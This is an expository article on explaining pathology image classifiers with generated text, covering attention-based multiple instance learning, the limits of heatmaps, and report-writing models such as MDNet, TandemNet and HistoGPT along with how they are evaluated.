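# Explaining Medical Image Classifiers by Generating Written Descriptions of Tissue Images

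## Tissue images, diagnostic networks and what counts as an explanation

A medical image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a diagnosis or another prediction, such as the grade of a tumour. In pathology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue, the input is usually a histology image, a microscope image of a thin, stained slice of tissue. Regulators have approved a few such classifiers for detecting cancer, but these output a label and a probability without giving reasons. One remedy is to add written reasons in terms a pathologist would use, such as crowded nuclei, fused glands or an area of dead tissue. However, a description can be true of the tissue and have no connection with how the classifier arrived at its label.

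Experts disagree about whether a classifier needs to come with an explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review more than 100 studies and describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that rated explainability as recommended but not essential for AI-based biomarkers. On that view, good results in clinical trials can justify a tool whose workings nobody can trace. Innani, You and colleagues hold that explanations are not always required but matter a good deal in early adoption and in high-stakes decisions.

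### From tissue to report

Before using a microscope, the pathologist records what the naked eye can see, such as the colour, weight and size of the specimen. The National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports*, a guide for patients, calls this the gross description. Laboratory staff then fix pieces of the tissue in formalin to stop them degrading, embed them in paraffin wax, cut very thin slices, mount the slices on glass and stain them. SNOMED International's *general cancer report structure* names haematoxylin and eosin (H&E) as the main stain. Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue to purple, and eosin colours most of what surrounds them pink.

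The pathologist examines the slides one at a time and writes a microscopic description, noting which normal and diseased features are present and which are absent. According to Susan G. Komen, a US breast cancer charity, the pathologist combines this with the gross description and the patient's clinical history to reach the diagnosis. A cancer report also covers how far the tumour has invaded nearby tissue and whether cancer cells reach the edge of the specimen. The College of American Pathologists publishes templates setting out what matters most for each type of cancer, according to the American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Pathology Report*.

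The surgeon or oncologist who acts on a pathologist's report seldom examines the slide, so the report has to describe the findings as well as give the diagnosis. These reports also give hospitals a large stock of images paired with expert text, which machine learning researchers want. A vision-language model is trained on such pairs so that it can compare images with text or write about them. Komura, Ochi and Ishikawa (2024), in *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis*, suggest that the text may help by indicating what matters clinically. Researchers commonly train image networks by rotating and recolouring pictures, which only teaches the networks what to ignore.

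This guidance is selective, however, because pathologists write down what bears on the diagnosis and have little reason to mention an ink smear on the slide or the tint of a particular scanner. A model that learns to write from their reports will also leave such details out.

### How a network gets from pixels to a diagnosis

A whole-slide image, the scan of an entire glass slide, often has billions of pixels. Software therefore cuts it into patches, small squares a few hundred pixels wide. A network called an encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. For instance, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) used patches of 256 by 256 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*.

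To classify a patch, the final layer computes a score for each possible diagnosis by taking a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the embedding. A standard function converts the scores into probabilities. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable. This procedure doesn't require any of the 512 numbers to correspond to a concept, which in this field means a tissue feature that a pathologist can name, such as necrosis or enlarged nuclei.

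Slides bring a further problem, because the hospital's records usually give one diagnosis for the whole slide and none for its patches. Multiple instance learning is the standard way round this. It trains the classifier from slide labels alone, by pooling the embeddings of all the patches into one. In the simplest version of the problem a slide is positive if at least one of its patches is. Taking the average of the embeddings drowns a small tumour in normal tissue, while taking the maximum keeps only the strongest signals and discards their context. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced both with a weighted average whose weights the network learns. If hₖ is the embedding of patch k, the slide's embedding z is

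z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_K h_K

and the attention weights come from a small network with learned parameters w and V:

aₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), where eₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)

The division makes the weights sum to 1 regardless of how many patches the slide has. A final layer then predicts the slide's diagnosis from z. Recent systems often keep a large pretrained encoder fixed and train only the pooling and the final layer.

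Papers in this field often report two measures of accuracy, AUROC and F1. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where precision is the share of positive calls that are correct and recall is the share of diseased cases that the classifier finds.

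### What a heatmap shows

Attention weights are easy to display as a heatmap. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020), which introduced a widely used slide classifier called CLAM, describes how to convert the attention scores to percentiles and paint each one at its patch's position on the slide. The heatmap shows where the heavily weighted tissue lies.

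A heatmap does not show which feature of the highlighted tissue mattered. A bright patch might contain crowded nuclei, a cluster of immune cells and a fold in the section, all shown in the same colour. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symb-xMIL* that heatmaps also do not explain how a classifier combines evidence from different regions.

A heatmap can also mislead about where the evidence is. If the last layer is linear, with weights v, patch k contributes aₖ(v·hₖ) to the score, but the heatmap shows only aₖ. When v·hₖ is negative, a bright patch counted against the diagnosis. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, measured this on artificial "slides" made of handwritten digits. The label depended on whether an 8, a 9, both or neither was present, so they knew which digits supported or contradicted each label. Standard attention pooling predicted the labels almost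 perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its attention weights also identified the supporting digits fairly well, scoring 87 out of 100 on a precision-recall measure. When the team also read low attention as evidence against the label, the average score over supporting and contradicting digits dropped to 53. Results on digits may not carry over to tissue, but researchers seldom know which patches of a real slide support or contradict its label. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, note that researchers widely use heatmaps to validate slide classifiers and look for new biomarkers, but have hardly investigated whether the maps are valid.

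### Faithful and plausible explanations

A captioning model produces a written description of an image, called a caption. Unlike a heatmap, a caption can name the features in the image. Whether it also explains a classifier depends on whether the standard is faithfulness or plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier used to reach its output. Plausibility is how closely it agrees with what an expert would say, regardless of what the classifier used.

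Innani and colleagues make a similar distinction, using the terms *causal validity* and *causability*. An explanation has causal validity if the feature it describes influences the classifier's prediction. Researchers test this by intervening, for example by covering a highlighted region and checking whether the predicted probability falls. An explanation has causability if it helps a pathologist form a useful, clinically meaningful understanding of the output, which only pathologists can judge.

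An explanation can have causal validity without causability, or causability without causal validity. If a survival model for brain tumours uses the edges of the slide, an explanation that points to the edges has causal validity but no causability. A pathologist will find an explanation sensible if it highlights cribriform glands, a sieve-like pattern associated with aggressive prostate cancer. But if the prediction stays the same when those glands are covered, the classifier is using something else and the explanation is misleading.

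Causal validity is close to faithfulness but requires experimental proof. It is a claim about the model, not about biology, since ink in an image can affect a prediction but doesn't cause disease. Causability requires more than plausibility, because an expert can agree with a description without learning from it why the model produced its output.

The review applies this thinking to text only once, when it remarks that vision-language models "primarily describe what is in an image" and not which features drive a particular prediction. Its supplement instead presents captioning as a way for AI models to communicate their reasoning in natural language. The remark is more accurate, because a captioning model separate from the classifier has no access to the classifier's reasoning.

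The usual scores for captions do not measure whether a caption explains the classifier's decision. BLEU, for example, measures how many of the short word sequences in a generated text also occur in a reference text written by a person. The calculation does not involve the classifier, so a high score shows only that the caption resembles a pathologist's. Captions can also contain confabulations, which are statements that the image does not support. Komura and colleagues warn that vision-language models can produce plausible but inaccurate descriptions of tissue. Captions without confabulations are a harder case, because they may describe the tissue accurately and still not explain the classifier's decision.

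### An invented slide with ink on it

In an invented example, a hospital trains a slide classifier to detect severe dysplasia, an advanced grade of abnormal growth that can precede cancer, in biopsies of the mouth lining. For years, one of its pathologists has marked the worst area with dots of blue ink on the glass before sending a slide to be scanned. As a result, ink and severe dysplasia almost always occur together in the training slides.

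To keep the arithmetic small, let a patch's embedding have only two numbers, d for dysplasia and i for ink, each either 0 or 1, and let all the attention fall on the inked patch. Training has produced the score

s = 0.2d + 4i − 2

which becomes a probability through the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A new slide arrives with dysplasia and ink, and the classifier returns severe dysplasia with a probability of 90%. Without the ink, the figure would be 14%. With the ink but no dysplasia, it would be 88%. The classifier is an ink detector. Meanwhile the caption reads "severe dysplasia with crowded, dark nuclei", and every word of it is correct. The heatmap looks fine too, because the ink sits on the lesion and the brightest patch is just where a pathologist would want it.

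*Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning* (Maleki, Afshari and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 12% of the slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections, have ink marks. *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images* (2024) observes that most pen marks lie near tissue of diagnostic importance, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut. Air bubbles and dust are less useful for this because they land anywhere on a slide.

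Besides pen marks, classifiers can use differences between hospitals as a shortcut. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, built training sets in which the diagnosis was increasingly correlated with the hospital that supplied the slide, then tested on slides where the two were unrelated. Across six encoders and four datasets, accuracy fell as the correlation in the training data grew stronger. A standard statistical correction for hospital differences made the overall score worse in 34 of 48 combinations.

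### Four ways to connect text to a classifier

Whether any text could expose the ink depends on how the text and the classifier are connected. Researchers have used four arrangements.

In one of them, the writer and the classifier share features. A single encoder computes the embedding, one branch of the network turns it into a diagnosis, and another turns it into sentences. A bladder cancer network that writes a report alongside its diagnosis works this way. On the invented slide, both branches receive the same embedding, with d and i both equal to 1. The diagnostic branch gives ink a weight of 4. The writing branch learned from pathologists' reports, which do not mention ink, so nothing in its training would lead it to give ink any weight. The network therefore bases its diagnosis on ink and writes a caption about dysplasia, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Adding sentences about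 ink to the training text would let the writing branch report that ink is present, but it would report the ink just as readily if the diagnostic branch ignored it. Training the two branches together may still push the encoder towards real tissue features. That would be a good reason to do it, but it would improve the classifier without explaining its diagnoses.

In a looser arrangement, a separate captioning model describes the same image, using the pixels but nothing from the classifier. If the ink detector were replaced with a sound one, the caption would stay the same, so it cannot show which classifier is in use. If a user asks about artefacts, the answer may include a sentence about blue ink, which might make an alert pathologist suspicious of the slide. Someone would still have to remove the ink and run the classifier again to find out whether it had relied on the ink.

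A system can instead compute the decision from the words. It first scores the image for named concepts or writes a description, and the diagnosis depends only on that output. When the output is a set of concept scores, the design is called a concept bottleneck. If ink is one of the concepts, readers can see the weight of 4 next to the word "ink". Otherwise, ink can affect the diagnosis only through the scores for other concepts.

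Sun and colleagues used an algorithm to find the concepts instead of fixing a list beforehand. They asked pathologists to name each concept from the image patches that activated it most strongly, then computed how much each one contributed to the prediction. In their prostate cancer classifier, three of the ten largest contributors had no diagnostic meaning and corresponded to out-of-focus areas and tissue borders. The team set the unwanted concepts to zero and retrained, and accuracy stayed at 0.916. Pathologists drawing up a list in advance might well have left out tissue borders.

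Even when a classifier decides from words, the network that produces the score for "severe dysplasia" may have learned to raise that score when ink is present. The text would then be faithful to the last step of the calculation but would not show the ink's influence. The hospital in the example would also have to replace its classifier with a new one, and would still not know what the old one had been doing.

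Another approach avoids that drawback by leaving a finished classifier unchanged and translating its internal numbers into text, so that a different classifier can yield a different description. This could reveal the ink if the method meets two conditions. First, it needs a way to express "ink". Concept vectors, which are directions in the embedding space along which a named concept increases, require someone to have thought of the concept and collected example images of it. Second, the method has to separate what the classifier encodes from what it uses. The embedding of the invented slide contains dysplasia and ink in equal measure, so a description based on the embedding alone would list both. Only the weights, 0.2 for dysplasia and 4 for ink, show that the ink led to the diagnosis. If a language model then turns the list into prose, it may drop the ink as out of place in a pathology report,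 and the doctor will again read about severe dysplasia.

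## Networks trained to classify and write a report together

In the mid-2010s, software for captioning photographs usually had two parts. An image network computed an embedding of the picture, and a language network turned the embedding into a sentence one word at a time. The language network was generally an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the words so far and uses it to choose the next one. Medical imaging groups borrowed this design and added a diagnosis, using the same image network to produce both the label and the text.

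### Describing a bird and justifying its name

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, worked on photographs of birds, but their distinction between introspection and justification applies equally to tissue. Introspection describes how a network arrived at its output, while justification points to visible evidence that fits the output. For a western grebe, a water bird, an introspective explanation might mention a network filter's high activation, while a justification would mention the bird's red eyes. The team chose to build justifications because people who know little about computer vision can use them, a choice that amounts to aiming for plausibility and leaving faithfulness aside.

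In their account, a justification must be true of the particular picture and mention something that sets the class apart. A plain description can fail to distinguish the class, since "a large bird with a white neck and black back" fits a Laysan albatross as well as a grebe. A definition, which a network writes from the class name alone, can be wrong about the picture. Their definition network described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, including one photographed without it.

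The LSTM received the species predicted by the classifier along with the image features. Training also included a reward equal to the probability that a second network assigned to the correct species, based on the generated sentence alone. The training and test data together contained 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with five sentences for each photograph.

Two experienced bird watchers then ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system averaged 2.78, the definition network 2.92 and the description network 3.11. The gaps are small, but on average the experts preferred sentences written without the image to sentences written from the image alone, which counts against treating a convincing sentence as evidence about the picture. The definition network also came slightly closer than the description network to what people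 had written about the individual photographs, scoring 43.8 against 42.0 on CIDEr, a text-overlap score that gives rare phrases more weight. Anyone who knows the species can guess most of what such a sentence will contain, just as a pathologist who knows a tumour's grade can guess most of its description.

Hendricks and colleagues also kept a photograph fixed and changed the species name they gave the LSTM. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a brightly coloured bird, the LSTM generated a sentence that mentioned a red belly and a blue head, including colours that were not in the photograph. When they gave a Baltimore oriole the same false label, the colours in the sentence were closer to the bird's own yellow-orange, so the image still had some influence.

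Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) warned in *Grounding Visual Explanations* that if an attribute is common in a class, a network may learn to cite it without using the image. They used a second model to check whether the phrases in a candidate sentence match something in the image. This check can catch a mention of a blue head that isn't in the image, but a feature that passes may still have played no part in the classification.

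### The bladder cancer dataset

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2017) brought the combination of label and text to pathology with *MDNet*, a network that diagnoses patches of bladder tissue and writes a short report on each. To train it, the team at the University of Florida collected H&E slides from 32 patients at risk of a papillary urothelial neoplasm, a growth on the lining of the bladder. They randomly cut 1,000 patches of 500 by 500 pixels from areas close to such growths.

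A pathologist looked at each patch without the patient's diagnosis and wrote a paragraph on five features of the cells:

- nuclear pleomorphism, or how much the nuclei vary in size and shape
- cell crowding
- cell polarity, or whether the cells keep their normal orientation
- mitosis, or cell division
- the prominence of the nucleoli, small bodies inside the nucleus

The paragraph ended with one of four conclusions: normal, low grade (which included growths of low malignant potential), high grade, or insufficient information.

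Four other doctors, none of them an expert in bladder cancer, then wrote their own versions while consulting the pathologist's. Each patch therefore has five reports but only one expert opinion, so a network that matches all five has been shown to agree with only one expert. The fixed list of topics also doesn't cover ink or folds in the tissue.

### How MDNet writes six sentences

MDNet's image network is a variant of the residual network, a common design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Zhang and colleagues sometimes joined the two end to end instead of adding them. This lets the final layer give separate weights to fine detail, such as a dividing cell, and to broader patterns, such as the orientation of a group of cells. The network represents a patch as a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers at each. The team trained it from scratch because no general-purpose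 encoder for medical images was available at the time.

The LSTM generates the report in six separate parts, five for cell features and one for the conclusion. It starts each part afresh from the same image embedding and a code for that part's topic. An example report in *MDNet* includes the sentence "Moderate nuclear crowding is seen" and ends with a conclusion of high-grade cancer.

MDNet can't base that conclusion on the findings above it, because the conclusion task does not receive the other five sentences. If someone changed "moderate" to "mild" in the sentence on crowding, the conclusion would stay the same. Readers will naturally assume that the conclusion follows from the findings, as it would in a pathologist's report.

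For each word, the LSTM also uses attention to draw on particular parts of the patch. Zhang and colleagues found that standard attention tended to highlight most of the image, so they sharpened it with the diagnosis. Let vᵢ be the 512 numbers at position i of the grid, and let w_c be the final layer's weights for diagnosis c. The network first computes a class map, with one number for each position:

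mᵢ = w_c · vᵢ

For word t, the attention weights aₜ and the resulting summary of the image zₜ are

aₜ = softmax(W tanh(U hₜ₋₁ + m))

zₜ = aₜ,₁v₁ + aₜ,₂v₂ + … + aₜ,₁₉₆v₁₉₆

Here hₜ₋₁ is the LSTM's summary of the sentence so far, W and U are learned, and softmax normalises the weights as in attention pooling. The LSTM uses zₜ, hₜ₋₁ and the previous word to predict the next word.

The score for diagnosis c comes from adding up the class map's values mᵢ over the grid. Unlike an ordinary attention heatmap, the class map therefore shows which positions raised the score and which lowered it, but it doesn't show which feature was responsible. The words are supposed to identify that feature, but nothing in the formula connects the word "crowding" with the reason mᵢ was high.

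During training, the image network learns from two errors, one in the diagnosis and one in the text. If g_D and g_T are the corresponding gradients, which determine how the weights should change to reduce each error, the size and direction of each update depend on

(1 − β) g_D + 5β g_T

The factor of 5 compensates for the smaller size of the text gradient. During training, β rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, so the image network learns only from the diagnoses at first and only from the text by the end. When β is one half, the diagnosis gradient has a weight of 0.5 and the text gradient a weight of 2.5. Because the text includes the conclusion, the network still learns from the diagnosis at the end of training. When the team removed the factor (1 − β), so that the diagnosis gradient kept its full weight, the accuracy of the diagnoses in the text fell by about four percentage points.

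### Better diagnoses with nearly the same BLEU score

To check whether the reports were medically right, Zhang and colleagues compared the diagnosis in each generated conclusion with the pathologist's. MDNet was correct for 78.4% of patches. Four baselines, which used a conventional captioning design and trained the image network before the LSTM, were correct for 72.6% to 74.4%. MDNet scored only slightly higher than the baselines on BLEU-4, the version of BLEU that counts matching sequences of up to four words, with 67.7 against 65.8 to 66.9. Two of the four baselines scored slightly higher than MDNet on CIDEr.

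Suppose a 40-word report differs from the pathologist's by one word in the middle, "low" instead of "high". It still matches on 39 of 40 single words, 37 of 39 pairs, 35 of 38 triples and 33 of 37 sequences of four. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a report with the wrong diagnosis scores 93 out of 100. A report with the right diagnosis, but worded differently from the pathologist's, could easily score lower.

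The bladder reports follow such a regular pattern that an ordinary LSTM can reproduce it, and every system in the comparison scored above 90 for matching single words. Text-overlap scores mostly measure how well a system reproduces this pattern. A medical error may involve only one or two words, so the team also measured diagnostic accuracy.

MDNet's accuracy gain was measured on only 200 held-out patches from six patients. Its lead of four percentage points over the best baseline amounts to about eight patches, and patches from the same patient tend to look alike.

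Joint training seems to account for the gain. When Zhang and colleagues kept the six writing tasks and the attention but trained the parts in two stages, like the baselines, accuracy was only 72.7%, or 71.6% when they further adjusted the image network. It is less clear that the content of the reports helped. The team suggests that the text gradient may act as noise, which can stop a large network from memorising a small dataset. They could have checked this by shuffling the reports among patches with the same diagnosis and training again, which would have kept the diagnosis and the noise but lost the details of each patch.

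### Whether the findings led to the label

Zhang and colleagues present the reports as justifications of the network's diagnostic process. If they are right, the image network has learned to detect crowded and irregular nuclei, and the system uses that information for both the diagnosis and the sentences. But the network might instead classify a patch as high grade in some other way, and the LSTM might then write what reports on high-grade patches usually contain.

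The team observed that the text's accuracy depended strongly on the image network's accuracy. This is compatible with either account, because a better encoder would improve both branches, and an LSTM that merely followed the label would produce correct text whenever the label was correct.

The design of the attention gives some reason to suspect that the text justifies a label the network has already chosen. The attention uses the class map for every word, and computing that map requires a diagnosis before the first word is written. In training, the pathologist's conclusion can supply the diagnosis, but on a new patch the network has to use its own prediction. The LSTM also receives the image embedding, which doesn't depend on the chosen class, so we can't tell from the design alone how much of the text comes from the label.

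In a retrieval experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the conclusion from a report, used the remaining findings as a query, and checked whether the best-matching patch had the right diagnosis. It did in 78.6% of cases, compared with 71.7% for the best baseline. The network had evidently learned which findings go with which diagnosis, but it could have done so from typical phrases for each grade, without being able to tell one high-grade patch from another.

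The comparison with the pathologist's judgement is weaker evidence still. The team asked the pathologist to outline the regions needed for the diagnosis in some test patches, and judged by eye that the class maps matched these outlines fairly well. Both fell mainly on the urothelium, the lining in which these tumours grow, and avoided the supporting tissue and the background. This suggests that the network relied on the right tissue, but pleomorphism, crowding and mitosis all occur in that lining, so the maps cannot show whether the network used the findings in its report.

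The bird experiment would have been a better test. The team could have kept a high-grade patch fixed, replaced the high-grade weights in the class map with the low-grade ones, and generated the five findings again. If the sentences on crowding and mitosis had changed to the mild findings typical of low-grade reports, the LSTM would have been basing them on the label. If they had stayed the same, the tissue would have been the more likely source. Hendricks and colleagues had published the method a year earlier, and it requires no new data or training.

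Changing the class map might leave the sentences unchanged only because the image embedding itself contains little more than the grade. Comparing MDNet with a definition network for bladder tissue, which writes the most common findings for each grade, would help detect this. MDNet would need to do better than this network on unusual patches, such as a high-grade patch with few dividing cells. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy for the individual findings, so this comparison is missing too. Even success on both tests would show only that the findings come from the tissue. Testing whether the diagnosis depends on them would require experiments that edit the image.

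### TandemNet and reports as input

The Florida group's next network, *TandemNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2017), can take a report as input. The group used the same bladder dataset. An LSTM encodes the five findings in a report as five vectors, and a single attention step distributes weights summing to 1 over these vectors and the 196 positions of the image grid. The final layers predict the diagnosis from the weighted sum and a plain average of the image positions. During training, the group randomly blanked out the text half of the time so that the network would also work without it. When they blanked it out less often, the network relied too heavily on the text and did poorly on images alone.

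TandemNet diagnosed 82.4% of the test cases correctly from the image alone, compared with 75.4% for a comparable image network trained without text. Training with reports thus improved the classifier even when it was given no report at test time.

Accuracy rose to 89.9% when the network was given a report. A doctor had already examined the tissue and written the relevant findings in that report, so it is evidence for the diagnosis and cannot count as the network's explanation of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the text is easier to classify than the images, and that they mainly aimed to make predictions without it.

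The attention weights on the five findings are the closest thing TandemNet has to a written explanation. Averaged over the dataset, cell crowding had a large weight for high-grade cancer, and nuclear pleomorphism had a small one for low-grade cancer. Because the weights belong to the network, the team goes too far in offering these averages as insight into how pathologists diagnose. Like attention heatmaps, the weights aren't a reliable guide to how the network makes its predictions either. Deleting the sentence on crowding and seeing whether the prediction changed would have been more informative.

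To check the attention maps, the team asked the pathologist, who had not seen the network's results, to mark important regions of some test patches. They compared the markings with the maps by eye and called the consistency surprisingly high, but did not measure the overlap. The maps also omit the plain average, a route from the image to the diagnosis that bypasses the attention step. Removing this route lowered image-only accuracy from 82.4% to 79.4%, so it had some effect on the predictions.

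TandemNet can also write reports. The team froze the image network and trained an LSTM to generate text from the average image features. They printed a few results next to the pathologist's descriptions and left full report generation to later work. These examples show that the network can produce accurate sentences, but not how often it does.

### Whole slides and newer components

The group moved from patches to entire slides in *Pathologist-level interpretable whole-slide cancer diagnosis with deep learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They used 913 slides from patients with bladder cancer and compared the system's diagnoses with those of 17 pathologists on 100 test slides. The system's mean accuracy was nearly 95% and the pathologists' about 84%, according to DocWire News' *Deep Learning AI Outperforms Pathologists in Diagnosing Cancer*. Pairs of pathologists disagreed on nearly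 24% of the test slides on average.

The published code divides the work among several networks. One finds the tumour, another learns to classify patches, and an MDNet-style model builds on the patch classifier to write descriptions. A further network then diagnoses the slide from numerical features extracted from selected regions.

This weakens the connection between text and diagnosis. MDNet learned to produce its label and sentences in a single training run, whereas in the 2019 system the slide's diagnosis comes from a separate network trained on features rather than sentences. A description of one region cannot show how that network weighed the region against the others. The comparison with pathologists tested diagnoses, so the 95% figure is not evidence that the descriptions were accurate or that they matched the system's reasons.

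Other groups adopted the design, mostly outside pathology. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) lists several systems that MDNet inspired, including TieNet, which writes reports on chest X-rays. Many later report-writing systems kept a classification task, but largely to improve the text. *A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation* (2020) describes two systems in which the language network received only the labels predicted from the image and no image features, so their reports could only elaborate on those labels.

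Researchers replaced the LSTM first. LSTMs do badly on long texts, a problem that MDNet avoided by writing each sentence separately. This worked because every bladder report covered the same topics. For reports whose topics varied, researchers added a second LSTM to plan the topic of each sentence, and later switched to the transformer, which can use all the earlier words directly when it generates a new one. The 2020 survey found only one transformer-based report generator. Two years later, the survey of explainable methods described transformers as the trend in recent work on radiology reports.

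Foundation models, which are large encoders already trained on a broad collection of images, have replaced purpose-built image networks. Halici, Cebeci and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction*, join a frozen pathology foundation model to a transformer that writes the report. The amount of data has changed even more. Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*, trained their model on 2.3 million whole-slide images, compared with 1,000 patches for MDNet. But freezing the encoder prevents errors in the text from changing the features a classifier would use, which removes the benefit MDNet got from learning both tasks together.

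## Captioning models that work apart from the classifier

If the image encoder is frozen, the text generator can be separate from the diagnostic network. Most current systems for describing tissue are separate captioning models. A hospital could add one to a classifier it already has without retraining anything.

### How a captioning model is built

HistoGPT, which writes reports on skin biopsies, is a fairly typical case. In *Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT*, Tran, Schmidle and colleagues (2025) describe building it from an image encoder and a language model that other groups had already trained. The largest version uses the encoder UNI, which was trained on over 100,000 slides and turns each patch of a slide into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A slide usually has between 1,000 and 10,000 patches, so another network uses attention to condense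 their embeddings into 640 vectors. The language model, BioGPT, had been trained on 15 million biomedical articles and no images.

To connect the two, the team inserted new layers between BioGPT's existing ones. If h is BioGPT's internal representation of the text so far and Z is the set of 640 image vectors, each new layer computes

h′ = h + tanh(α) · attention(h, Z)

where α is a learned number. In layers of this kind α normally starts at zero, so the language model begins training as if there were no image, and the image gains influence as training adjusts α.

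Training had two stages. The condensing network first learned to predict each patient's diagnosis. The team then froze everything except the new layers and trained those to predict the pathologist's report word by word, by minimising

−Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Z)

where wₜ is word t of the report. A word can be probable because the image shows the feature, or because reports that begin this way usually go on to mention it. The formula rewards both equally. The order of the text matters too. The training reports, from a Munich hospital, open with the final diagnosis and give the microscopic findings afterwards, so HistoGPT picks a diagnosis first and then writes findings that are probable given that diagnosis.

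### From 991 slides to 189,000

PathCap (2020) was an early attempt to caption whole slides, using views of the tissue at several scales. In *Inference of Captions from Histopathological Patches*, Tsuneki and Kanavati (2022) released PatchGastricADC22, a set of 262,777 patches from 991 slides of stomach cancer, with one caption per slide. The captions came from the reports of a single Tokyo hospital and used only 277 different words. Their model paired an encoder trained on ordinary photographs with a recurrent language network like MDNet's.

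The model's best version had an average BLEU-4 score of 0.324, with a standard deviation of 0.354. Some captions matched the reference closely, while others scored below 0.1. The model usually got the name of the tumour's subtype nearly right and made most of its mistakes in describing the tissue. This makes it poorly suited to explaining a diagnosis, because a classifier already supplies the subtype and the reader wants the description.

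HistoGPT's training and test data comprised 15,129 slides from 6,705 patients with 167 skin diseases. *WILSON* (Alfasly, Uegami and colleagues, 2026) used about 189,000 slides covering 42 organs. Its model arranges 64 selected regions of tissue, at several magnifications, in an eight-by-eight grid and processes the grid as one image. This greatly reduces computation, but the model cannot describe anything outside the selected regions. All three training collections came from a single institution, so each model learned one hospital's reporting habits.

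### How pathologists judged the texts

Tran and colleagues report that HistoGPT's text matches the quality of human reports for common skin tumours. Two dermatopathologists compared generated and original reports on 100 cases. They found no difference in about 45% of cases and preferred the generated report in about 15%, leaving roughly 40% in which they preferred the human report. However, HistoGPT had received the correct diagnosis before writing, so the comparison tested how well it could write up someone else's diagnosis. The two doctors also hardly agreed with each other. Their kappa on the five most common diseases was 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

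The team also tested HistoGPT without this help. Pathologists at the Mayo Clinic in the United States gave the top mark of 5 to 24 of 25 reports on basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, but gave a 0 or 1 to 15 of 25 reports on inflamed or tumour-free tissue. At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, only 13 of 50 reports reached 3, the lowest mark for a report whose errors would not affect treatment. When Mayo dermatopathologists marked the same 50 reports, 33 reached 3. HistoGPT sometimes got the subtype of basal cell carcinoma wrong, and this lowered marks more in the Netherlands because treatment depends on the subtype under Dutch guidelines.

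WILSON, the newer model, still does worse on slides from an outside collection. Five pathologists rated its captions from 0 to 10, and the average was 5.76 on Mayo slides and 4.58 on the outside slides. PRISM2, an earlier captioning model, scored 5.41 on the Mayo slides and 0.64 on the others, so a good rating on one collection evidently doesn't reliably predict a good rating on another.

Pathologists' time is expensive, so large comparisons rely on automatic scores. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*, ran a contest in which 24 teams wrote reports on slides from seven organs. The score was

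0.15 × (ROUGE + BLEU) + 0.4 × KEY + 0.3 × EMB

ROUGE and BLEU measure word overlap, KEY measures overlap in clinical keywords, and EMB compares embeddings of the two texts. In one prostate biopsy, tumour made up 5% of the tissue. Three systems gave the right diagnosis and grade but estimated the tumour at 15%, 50% and 90%, and all three scored about 0.975 out of 1. Four systems that missed the cancer still scored around 0.4. The formula penalises the 90% estimate most, but only slightly, even though it is eighteen times the true figure.

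The reference texts in this contest mostly name the organ, the procedure, the type of disease and its grade, so even a report that matched them perfectly would give few reasons for its diagnosis. The organisers also removed slides with poor focus or staining and cases that experts found equivocal. A system trained on the remaining slides has few examples from which to learn how to describe artefacts or leave a diagnosis open.

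### Confabulated findings and excess precision

Some of HistoGPT's errors were misreadings, such as mistaking red blood cells for eosinophils, immune cells that stain a similar pink. Others look more like learned associations. Surgeons sometimes cut out more skin around the site of an earlier tumour, and HistoGPT tended to report a tumour in these specimens when none was left.

The contest systems often chose a precise diagnosis where a pathologist would have kept a broad one. Where the reference report gave only "fibroepithelial lesion", a family of breast growths, they frequently named a specific type. They also tended to upgrade atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth in the milk ducts, to an early form of cancer. General-purpose models have similar trouble. *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation* (Aubreville et al., 2026) found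 that these models made considerable errors in both diagnosis and description, though their use of suitable medical terms can make them seem competent.

HistoGPT also draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so one slide can produce several different reports. For a mole that also had features of seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, only one report in ten mentioned the mole. A trained classifier normally returns the same output for the same slide, so this variation comes entirely from how the text is generated.

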